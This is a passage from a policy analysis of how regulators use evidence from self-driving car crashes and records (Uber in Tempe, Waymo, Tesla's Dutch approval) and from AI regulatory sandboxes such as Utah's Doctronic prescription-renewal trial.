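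NHTSA (2020) reasoned that developers had not agreed on how to judge the safety information in the assessments, and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to advance transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more consensus. The objection has some force, since the NTSB itself accepted that measuring how well a system perceives its surroundings would be hard. But regulators need no new science to ask whether a company checks that its operators are watching the road, and the NTSB considered Uber's failure to check this decisive.

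NHTSA is working on binding rules for how automated vehicles must behave on the road and plans to finish them before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The article links the plan to recent incidents, including Waymo robotaxis driving through construction zones at speed and failing to stop for school buses, but does not mention the Tempe crash.

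This slow response is not unusual. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman points out that many of the board's recommendations on highly automated vehicles never get a satisfactory response, and that NHTSA is a notable offender.

### Who changed their rules

Pennsylvania is the clearest example of another government drawing on the crash. Uber's self-driving unit had its headquarters in Pittsburgh, and the state had no guidance for testing before the crash. The state's transportation department published guidance in July 2018. Members of the task force that wrote it told the NTSB that the crash, and how Uber had conducted its testing, had significantly influenced the guidance.

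The guidance seems to address what went wrong in Tempe. Applicants have to explain how they will deal with tired or inattentive operators. To test above 25 mph, they need either a second person in the front of the car or extra training for a single operator. Applying is voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had applied by late 2019, and the department asked each for more information before granting a permit. All six were using two operators.

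Pennsylvania had set up its task force in 2016, so it would probably have issued some guidance anyway. It also acted 16 months before the NTSB finished its report, so news coverage and Uber's local presence may have mattered more than the official findings. Pennsylvania had allowed the same company to test the same system on its own roads and became stricter after someone died elsewhere, so it was not a strict state that had waited while others took the risk.

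California approved its rules for testing cars without an operator in February 2018, before Herzberg died, so they were not a response to her death, even though they took effect in April.

The NTSB has also tried to apply the lessons to trucks. In 2023 the agency that regulates trucks argued that it did not need to change its rules for partly automated ones, because a licensed driver would always be behind the wheel. The NTSB replied that its investigations, including the one in Tempe, did not support this assumption. In Britain, Thatcham, a test centre that does not write the rules, had already studied the crash closely enough to recreate it.

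Uber changed the most. It stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and did not resume until December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in the car, installed cameras that warn an operator who looks away, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed, accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks, and no longer delayed emergency braking. In Uber's own simulation, it braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg. That result is limited evidence, since engineers who know exactly how a system failed can usually fix that failure.

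### How much one crash can teach

Regulators can learn very little from a single crash about how often self-driving cars kill people. The Tempe route was 11.2 miles long, so 50,000 trips come to about 560,000 miles. American drivers kill roughly 1.1 people per 100 million miles, so we would expect about 0.006 deaths over that distance. Comparing that figure with the one death in Tempe is a poor guide to the danger of the technology as a whole, because it picks out the route where someone died and leaves out the miles that Uber and other companies drove elsewhere without killing anyone.

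The crash is much more informative about how such a system can fail. The logs show that the software discarded an object's history whenever it reclassified the object, which would have happened on other roads too. Even without a crash rate, a regulator can ask other developers whether their software does the same. Each company writes its own software, so this finding may transfer poorly. The findings about operators transfer much more easily, because any company that relies on a person to watch a mostly reliable machine faces the same problem.

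However, the most transferable findings were also the least new. Research on automation complacency goes back more than half a century, and in 2017 the NTSB had already blamed overreliance on automation for a fatal Tesla crash in Florida. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote that the Tempe crash was "predictable and avoidable". The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said "You do not have to have the crash first" when urging other companies to build their own safety management systems, according to Transport Topics.

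## Crash data from American roads and its use by foreign regulators

The logs from Tempe show how one self-driving system failed, but a regulator deciding whether to admit such cars also wants to know how often they kill people. Few countries could measure that in their own trials. In a good year, American drivers kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If a self-driving system had the same death rate, its chance of covering *m* hundred million miles without a death would be e^(−1.09*m*), which falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. A system has to drive that far without killing anyone before we can be 95% confident that it is no worse than the average driver. A fleet of 100 test cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need 55 years.

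One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. A system that is 20% safer than human drivers would still cause some deaths, so showing that it is safer at all would take about 5 billion miles.

The distance also depends on how safe the roads already are. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate in 2022 at 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, which would shorten the test to 224 million miles. At the Dutch rate of about five deaths per billion kilometres, the test would take 600 million kilometres (373 million miles). A small country with safe roads therefore needs more evidence than the United States and has fewer cars to supply it. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so most comparisons between self-driving cars and people use injury rates instead.

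### Waymo's record in five American cities

Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and nearly 9 million in Atlanta. The total is close to the threshold of 275 million miles, but that threshold assumes no deaths, and Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries in its main comparison.

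Waymo compares its crashes, which it has to report to NHTSA, with those of ordinary drivers in the same counties. The human figures come from police records and official traffic estimates for passenger vehicles, and exclude freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because denser districts have more crashes. It also raises the human figure for injuries, since NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo used this method in a peer-reviewed study of the company's first 56.7 million miles.

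| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The ranges are based on the approximate number of Waymo crashes in each row (3, 80 and 183) and treat the human figures as exact. They account for chance but not for a badly chosen benchmark. Without the adjustment for unreported injuries, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

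Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, show similar results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

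### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of self-driving cars and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars and judged that a reasonable person would definitely or possibly have reported 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, and they rarely ran into the back of another vehicle.

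Nobody died in those 50 million miles. At the study's fatal crash rate for human drivers, we would expect about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, with a 33% chance of none, so the absence of deaths is weak evidence about the risk of fatal crashes.

The IIHS and Waymo benchmarks differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo's figure for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure falls to about 4.6, still more than three times the IIHS figure. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two nearly agree once the adjustment is removed. The gap in San Francisco probably remains because IIHS used the whole urban area around the city, whereas Waymo's figure reflects the dense districts where its cars do most of their driving. Waymo's choice seems fairer, but measured against the IIHS figure, Waymo's current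 injury rate in San Francisco would be about 47% lower than that of human drivers instead of 90%.

Empty cars also lower the injury rate of driverless cars. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes of similar severity and found that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in how often someone is injured. This effect will persist if robotaxis keep driving empty, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that they do so for nearly half of their miles in California. Having fewer people in cars is a benefit, but it is not evidence of better driving, and the extra traffic from empty cars could offset some of that benefit.

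Teoh and colleagues note that beating the average driver does not make a system safe, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. They also warn against applying Waymo's result to other companies or future locations. Waymo was the only operator that published its driverless mileage. Cruise, whose car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the study, but without its mileage nobody can tell whether its crash rate was high. A company with a poor safety record has little reason to publish mileage that would reveal it.

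### The federal crash-reporting order

Most of this evidence exists because of the Standing General Order, which the American regulator NHTSA issued in 2021. It requires companies to report crashes involving self-driving systems and the more capable kinds of driver assistance if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA mainly wanted to find defects and order recalls, but it also publishes the reports, so regulators anywhere can read them.

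The original order required companies to report almost any physical contact involving a self-driving car. One company reported that a car had scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers in California and Texas generally have to report a crash without injuries only if it causes at least $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even then. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 set minimum amounts of damage closer to the police thresholds. This makes comparisons with human drivers easier, but counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Regulators also lose reports of some minor collisions that might have given an early hint of a fault.

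The order still does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage every month by location and state whether a person was supervising.

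The reports also need a lot of cleaning. Companies often filed several for the same crash, and the IIHS team reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. Jang found that operators use different codes for a car with no driver, so a researcher who searches for the obvious code finds almost only Waymo's crashes. Towing is also a misleading sign of severity, because operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In Jang's data, only the self-driving car was towed in 791 crashes and only the other vehicle in 159, although the self-driving car was usually the one hit.

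Jang's study examines what kinds of crash occur, so it doesn't need the missing mileage data and can include every operator. Driverless cars have relatively few single-vehicle crashes and few collisions while turning across oncoming traffic. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, they hit another vehicle about one-eighth as often as they were hit. A regulator can learn from this where a system is weak compared with human drivers, but not whether it crashes more or less often overall.

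Much of the detail about each crash is in the company's own description. Jang had a language model read these descriptions and decide which vehicle had struck the other. The coded fields showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model reached that conclusion in only seven of them, apparently because it followed the operator's wording. A foreign official who read only the descriptions might well make the same mistake.

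### From one city to another

Waymo's injury rate varies little from city to city, between 0.52 per million miles in Austin and 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's percentage reduction relative to that benchmark therefore depends mostly on how often human drivers crash in each city.

Estimates of Waymo's safety benefit abroad depend on whether it would keep its American crash rate or its American percentage reduction relative to human drivers. Suppose that human drivers in a foreign city have one injury crash per million miles, counted in the same way. If Waymo kept its overall American rate of 0.67, its rate would be a third lower than theirs. If it kept its American reduction of 82%, its rate would be 0.18. The data from the five cities fit the first assumption better, so a place with safe roads should probably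 expect a reduction smaller than 82%.

Atlanta is the most recent test of whether the results hold in a new American city. In June 2026 Waymo reported 86% fewer injury crashes there than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles, and noted that Atlanta has its own road layouts and traffic patterns. Human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, so there are still too few miles to say much about serious harm. Early figures can be misleading, as they were in Austin. The IIHS study put Waymo's crash rate there 3% above that of human drivers, based on two crashes, but after 21 million miles Waymo's injury rate is 84% below its benchmark.

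Waymo acknowledges that none of the five cities has much snow. When the IIHS results came out, Colorado's transport department republished *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement from GHSA, the association of state highway-safety offices. Colorado gets plenty of snow, so the finding might not hold there in winter.

Companies and regulators still collect local evidence. Waymo began gathering data in Tokyo in April 2025 with human drivers, according to a Reuters report cited in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026). In California, where Waymo has driven more than half its miles, the state's public utilities regulator collects ride data. Waymo's crash and mileage files are free to download, so an authority in London, Tokyo or New York could use the Phoenix data without leaving any public trace.

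### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is harder to assess, because its safety depends on the driver as well as the software. It steers, brakes and changes lanes in cities and on motorways, and drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road. RDW approved it on 10 April 2026, making the Netherlands the first EU country to allow it. The system did not fully comply with UN Regulation 171, the international rules for driver assistance, so RDW used an EU exemption for new technology. Ford had used the same exemption for its hands-free motorway system.

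RDW judged that the American version was not comparable, so it relied on European evidence. Over more than 18 months, it carried out more than 1,000 test runs, totalling over 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads in a range of weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. Tesla compared these test vehicles with its recent models without the system, and RDW's data experts reviewed the company's statistics.

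Testing of this kind can show how a car handles a busy junction or whether it notices an inattentive driver, but 1.8 million kilometres is far too short a distance to show how often people die. RDW also became more cautious in its public statements. In April it described the system as safer than other driver-assistance systems, but by June as "at least as safe".

By June, Dutch customers had driven 24 million kilometres with the system, 13 times the distance in the European data behind its approval. At that pace, they would still need four or five years to reach the 600 million kilometres needed to show that the system is no deadlier than the average Dutch driver. RDW now requires Tesla to report on the system's safety every month instead of every year, and can order changes if the data show a problem.

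The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit that campaigns for safer roads, wrote to RDW six days after the approval. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asked whether the agency had known that NHTSA was investigating the system in the United States. One investigation concerned cars that might not detect when glare or similar conditions had impaired their cameras, and another concerned traffic violations such as running red lights. ETSC also noted that the NTSB had recently found that drivers' overreliance on driver assistance contributed to two fatal American crashes.

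As with the Tempe crash, a type of failure seen in America can be worth checking for in other countries even if crash rates differ there. There is little reason to expect European drivers to be less prone to overreliance than American ones. In its June explanation, RDW described its own tests at length but did not mention the American investigations, although it may have dealt with them privately.

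### The dispute over Tesla's evidence

After the Dutch approval, Tesla sent safety studies to regulators across Europe. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that seven traffic-safety researchers examined the company's methods and found that those methods could not support its claims.

Tesla's European study compared its professional drivers, who were using the system, with all ordinary Tesla owners. The professionals had driven tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, too few to compare crashes, while the owners had driven hundreds of millions. Tesla instead counted events that it treated as signs of danger, including honking, hard cornering, sudden braking and infrequent use of the indicators. The researchers considered honking and indicator use poor guides to crash risk. Hard braking is a better guide, but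 its relationship to crash rates is uncertain. All seven researchers said the study provided no evidence for Tesla's main argument to regulators, that the system prevents fatal crashes.

The choice of drivers is probably the more serious flaw. Professionals know the system's weaknesses and are paid to watch it, so we can learn little from their results about an owner who has used it every day for six months and begun to trust it.

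Reuters also obtained correspondence showing that Tesla repeatedly tried to make the Dutch review less intensive and had some influence on how RDW tested the system. RDW's staff often replied in conciliatory terms, writing of "shared" objectives. Five experts on the regulation of self-driving cars who read the exchanges had concerns about the agency's impartiality. RDW responded that it assesses all manufacturers independently and that contact with them is routine. A regulator can hardly test a complex product for 18 months without cooperating with its maker, and the emails do not show that the system failed a test. But they matter to other countries that were relying on RDW's judgement.

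Tesla later published data from ordinary customers, which is an improvement. Basenor's *Tesla Drops Massive FSD Safety Dataset Ahead of Oct 6 EU Vote*, a post on a Tesla accessory seller's blog, describes more than 100 million kilometres driven by over 70,000 Europeans. Tesla claimed its cars were 4.1 times less likely to crash with the system on than when driven manually. However, drivers choose when to switch it on, and if they do so mainly on easy roads, the system will look safer than it is. Even over this distance, we would expect only about half a death at the Dutch rate of road deaths.

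### How the rest of Europe used the Dutch decision

The Netherlands was stricter about this product than the United States but more permissive than the rest of the EU. Under EU rules, any member state could recognise the Dutch approval without waiting for a joint decision. Lithuania did so in May, and Estonia, Denmark and Belgium were also among the first. By early December about a dozen countries had recognised it, including Italy, the largest so far.

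Countries could recognise the Dutch approval without new testing, and Slovenia did so, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla's FSD*. Finland's transport agency also based its review on the Dutch decision (Vimal, 2026, *Finland may approve Tesla FSD system ahead of EU vote*). As with reliance on foreign drug assessments, the first countries to follow were mostly adopting another agency's judgement. Lithuania, for example, can have seen only a few weeks of Dutch driving. Countries that decided in the autumn could have learned much more from it.

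Other European governments had doubts about Tesla's Full Self-Driving system. In April the Swedish Transport Administration urged the EU to reject it unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits (Vimal 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). At a committee meeting in Brussels in May, Nordic officials also questioned its use on winter roads and its name (EV Magazine, *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*). France initially opposed the system because of its speeding and how it monitors drivers, then announced in September that France would run its own tests.

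Under this pressure, Tesla reduced how far drivers could let the car exceed the posted limit from 50% to 10%, which lowered the maximum speed in a 50 km/h zone from 75 to 55 km/h. According to Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the margin now also resets to zero whenever the car starts, drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and warnings to inattentive drivers come sooner. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November. The smaller margin still does not meet the Swedish agency's April request for no speeding at all.

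The objections were mostly to what the system was designed to do, so officials could raise them without injury data. Early use also provided some evidence. Claims Journal reports that in September a Belgian safety group found that the system often misread speed limits, which makes even a 10% margin less reassuring. The countries that held out benefited from waiting, because they will get a more cautious version than the one Dutch drivers first used.

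The EU has postponed its vote on approving Tesla's self-driving technology several times. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that two earlier meetings ended without a vote and that the Commission has moved the next meeting to 15 December. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Germany's transport minister backed approval in October (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*, 2026). On 4 December France's transport minister said France would vote in favour (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). France has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads. Jakobi reports that the Commission still wants further technical changes before approval.

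A rejection would cancel the approvals that the Netherlands and the others have already granted. Jakobi says this would happen after six months. According to ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, a favourable vote would require the Commission to start bringing the UN rules into line with what it had authorised. One country's exemption could therefore become the standard for every manufacturer.

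### Software versions and confidential files

Unlike a pill, car software changes every few months, so a regulator has to judge how much of the old safety record still applies to the new version. Waymo's 271 million miles span several years of releases. Its record has stayed good throughout, which suggests that the company's methods for approving updates work but doesn't prove that the next update will be safe. Tesla changed its system to satisfy France and Germany, so part of the Dutch record now comes from a version that its drivers no longer use. Those changes should make the system safer, so the older record is more likely to overstate the danger than understate it.

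Regulators and researchers can judge such differences only if they know which version was running. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two American cases from October 2025. In each, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 stopped in a live freeway lane with driver assistance on, another vehicle hit it, and its driver died. Tesla reported both crashes to NHTSA as the order requires, but it had the crash description, the software version and the field stating where the system was meant to operate redacted as confidential business information.

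The Dutch safety review is also not public. Popa reports that RDW sealed it at Tesla's request, and RDW says that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it during approval, which limits what it can publish. Companies have legitimate secrets, and RDW might learn less if it could not protect them. But secrecy prevents everyone who relies on RDW's conclusions from checking them, including researchers who might otherwise have found errors in Tesla's statistics before a dozen countries accepted the approval.

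The software version would be a small thing to disclose. Without it, a safety official in Stockholm reading the reports of the two freeway deaths can't tell whether the software involved has anything in common with the system now awaiting a vote, and would have to ask Tesla or NHTSA.

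## Supervised AI trials in regulatory sandboxes

Foreign officials struggle to use Tesla's and Waymo's records partly because nobody settled in advance what the companies would record and publish. In a regulatory sandbox, the authority can settle this before the trial starts.

Utah has put many of the documents from its AI sandbox online, so we can follow one trial closely. The legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust how an existing rule applies to a particular AI product for a supervised period. A company from any industry can apply if state law blocks its product or is unclear about it.

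The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes the steps before a trial. Office staff review the proposal and then send it to outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience. The company may revise the proposal in response to their findings. It then gives the office a version of the product to test and try to break, along with its privacy policy, customer agreement and insurance policy. Finally, the office and the company negotiate an agreement.

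### What Utah waived for Doctronic

Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. It proposed that its AI renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, a task that takes up a lot of doctors' time. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county.

Utah law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties had signed by 24 October 2025, the state's licensing division promised not to enforce that law against prescription renewals issued by Doctronic's AI. It made the same promise to any doctor whose name appears on a renewal only because the AI issued it. The state also relaxed some telehealth rules, including the duty to create medical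 records and make them available to patients, but Doctronic must log every decision the AI makes.

The agreement does not change federal law, privacy law or patients' right to sue. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford scholar, notes in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system. An injured patient might therefore have to argue in court about whether the agreement or the terms of service applies.

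To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent health changes. It can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, and the pharmacist sees that an AI issued the renewal. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. It passes complicated cases to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

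The agreement reduces the doctors' role as the number of patients grows.

| Patients | What doctors review | What the company measures |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | How often the AI approves a request, how often doctors agree, technical failures |
| Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
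| Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

This is close to the limited release that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend in their model, but 1,250 patients is a small number for finding rare harms. Suppose that the AI, working alone, would seriously harm one patient in 1,000. Doctors should catch most such errors among the first 250 patients, so any harm would mainly appear among the next 1,000. The probability of at least one case among them would be 63%. If the AI harmed one patient in 10,000, the probability would be under 10%.

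After that, most errors would escape review. If 10,000 renewals included ten dangerous ones, doctors checking 5% of them would have a 40% chance of seeing at least one, and checking 10% would raise that to 65%. To learn of errors the doctors missed, the state would depend on complaints and on reports of harm "of which Participant becomes aware". Nobody has to follow up with patients to check how they are.

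The company promised to review clinical outcomes yearly, but only once it reached the sampling stage. The agreement lasted 12 months from signing, and the service did not open until January 2026. The trial would have ended before the first review unless the state granted the one permitted extension of up to a year.

### The medical board and the FDA

The state's medical licensing board learned of the trial after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a new clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

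The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They invited the board to review the data with them and to look at future proposals, but complained that it had acted outside a public meeting.

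The state had the better argument about the immediate danger, because no renewal could reach a pharmacy without a doctor's approval. But that argument covers only the first 250 patients, and the board was mainly worried about what would follow. The board was also right about the process, because Doctronic had presented the trial in its proposal as a chance for the board to learn and had promised it the performance results. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

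Some of the state medical board's concerns have already affected the trial. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, have come off the list of those eligible for renewal in response to safety concerns. The list of about 190 drugs includes blood thinners, which the board's chairman, Alan Smith, noted can be dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last visit.

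Utah can waive only its own laws. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says in *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) that such trials raise the question of whether the software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission before use. Doctronic regards its AI as practising medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's approval.

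The FDA has said it has not authorised any AI chatbot and has indicated that it will mostly leave the field alone. It is formally the strict authority and Utah the permissive one, but the trial is possible because Utah suspended its own rules and the FDA has not intervened. A future FDA could take a different view without any new evidence from Utah.

### The first five months

Before the trial, the main evidence for Doctronic's AI was a study by the company's scientists of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan was consistent with the doctor's in 99.2%. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure pill. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have asked for data on renewals before the launch.

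The state published its first such data in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describe the results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. Of the cases the AI passed on, doctors thought it was right to do so in 69% and too cautious in 31%.

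A second doctor reviewed the recommended renewals that the first had questioned, and mostly thought the extra information was unnecessary. At least one of the two doctors was satisfied with 97% of recommended renewals. This figure is less impressive than it looks because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctor had accepted, and a second doctor might have questioned some of them. The 91% figure is therefore fairer, although it may partly reflect ordinary disagreement between doctors.

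The sample was small. If each of the first 250 patients had made one request, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals, and the 91% would be compatible with a true rate between about 86% and 94%. One doctor would have questioned about 16 renewals, and both doctors about five.

The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If the AI never asked about an ulcer, the reviewing doctor would probably not have known about it and would have approved the blood thinner. High agreement therefore shows that the AI draws reasonable conclusions from its notes, but it is much weaker evidence that the notes are complete.

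The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether Doctronic should have to check a patient's existing electronic health record before its AI renews a prescription. It judges the benefits against the information American doctors usually have when they renew one. This is the right comparison because many doctors renew prescriptions without seeing the patient. But the trial agreement doesn't include a comparison group of patients whose doctors renew their prescriptions in the ordinary way, so the trial can't show whether the AI makes more mistakes than doctors do.

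Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group that backed the board, warned in its letter that doctors supervising an AI may end up rubber-stamping its decisions. The doctors questioned 9% of the renewals, which suggests that they were doing more than that. Their attention might still fade over time, as it did among Uber's test operators.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months after the launch, mentions no reports of serious harm. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and doctors as carrying "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone trying to misuse the system might exploit, though the office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. We would expect no serious harm while doctors approved every renewal, so its absence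 tells us little about the AI on its own.

The office also acknowledges on the page that it had no robust evidence of benefits. It had agreed with Doctronic to collect safety data first and measure economic and public health outcomes later. This order makes sense for protecting patients, but another state deciding whether to copy the trial would also want to know whether it leads more people to take their medicine.

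### Who has learned from Utah

Medical Economics (2026) reported at the launch that the Utah office planned to publish the results for other states and federal regulators. Doctronic must send the office a monthly report with the numbers of approvals and denials, doctors' rates of agreement, complaints, and a random sample of cases with personal details removed. After the trial, it must submit a final report on any harm, complaints and lawsuits.

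In March, Mello criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing the company's findings. By the summer, the state had published its five-month summary and, according to Fierce Healthcare, had begun an independent review. Outsiders still see mostly summaries. Utah's public records law applies to the office, but the agreement classifies the company's application as a protected record.

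Other states show signs of interest. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and Texas and Wyoming have similar programmes for waiving rules. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services, and Perrone found that many follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. None of this shows a government citing Utah's results. A template can spread whether or not the chatbot works, a difficulty Volden and colleagues identified in studies of how policies spread.

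Adam Meier, who directs health policy at Cicero, told Perrone that "Whoever goes first is going to take the slings and arrows", referring to opposition from doctors and other health workers. If he is right, Utah has made it politically easier for the next state to allow AI prescribing, even if that state learns nothing from the data.

In September 2026, Utah allowed another company, Nolla Health, to use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne creams and other treatments applied to the skin. A doctor will approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI will issue prescriptions by itself and a doctor will review them daily. After that, doctors will check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and the trial excludes severe acne.

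The acne trial may well be safer than Doctronic's, because an acne cream carries less risk than a blood thinner. But doctors were still approving every Doctronic renewal in early July, so Utah could have had little evidence about how well an AI prescribes alone when the state allowed a second company to try.

### British and European sandboxes

Other sandboxes differ in how much they relax the rules and in who gets to see what happened.

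In Britain, the MHRA runs the AI Airlock for AI medical tools, and its second phase lasted from April 2025 to May 2026. Developers work with the regulator and health-service experts on a specific problem, such as how to detect when a tool invents answers, largely through simulations and existing data. The Airlock waives no rules, and a product must still meet the ordinary ones for medical devices before sale. The MHRA has published reports on the first phase, so regulators abroad can read about the methods, but they will find little about injuries because the Airlock is designed to answer questions before patients are at risk.

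The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, has run a sandbox since 2016. A firm tests a product on a limited number of real customers, and the FCA can give the firm a restricted licence, individual guidance or a waiver of some FCA rules. Since 2025 the FCA has also offered AI Live Testing, in which its staff work with firms that are using AI with real customers.

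Firms in the original sandbox give the FCA a final report, while the public mostly gets lists of participants and general lessons. In its 2017 review of the sandbox's first year, the FCA reported that it had accepted 50 of 146 applicants, and that about 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first round were moving toward a wider launch. A foreign regulator would learn more from how many customers lost money and how they lost it.

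The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The EU has postponed the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but must still compensate anyone it harms.

At the end of a trial, the national authority writes an exit report on what the company did and what was learned. The company can use the report as evidence that its product complies. The Commission and the board of national regulators may read it only if the company agrees, and publication requires the national authority's agreement as well. A company whose product did badly has the least reason to agree, just as Cruise had little reason to publish its mileage.

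The Act partly makes up for this by requiring national authorities to report every year on their sandboxes, including incidents and lessons learned, and to publish those reports or summaries of them. Their usefulness will depend on whether authorities are willing to describe failures in enough detail for others to recognise them.

| Scheme | Rules relaxed | People exposed | Who sees the results |
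|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | State licensing and telehealth rules | Patients who choose to use the AI | The state office every month; the public through summaries |
| AI Airlock | None | Few or none | The MHRA and participants; the public through reports |
| FCA sandbox | Some FCA rules, case by case | Limited numbers of customers | The FCA; the public mainly through general lessons |
| EU AI Act | Fines, if the company acts in good faith | Depends on the trial | The national authority; others with the company's agreement; the public through yearly reports |

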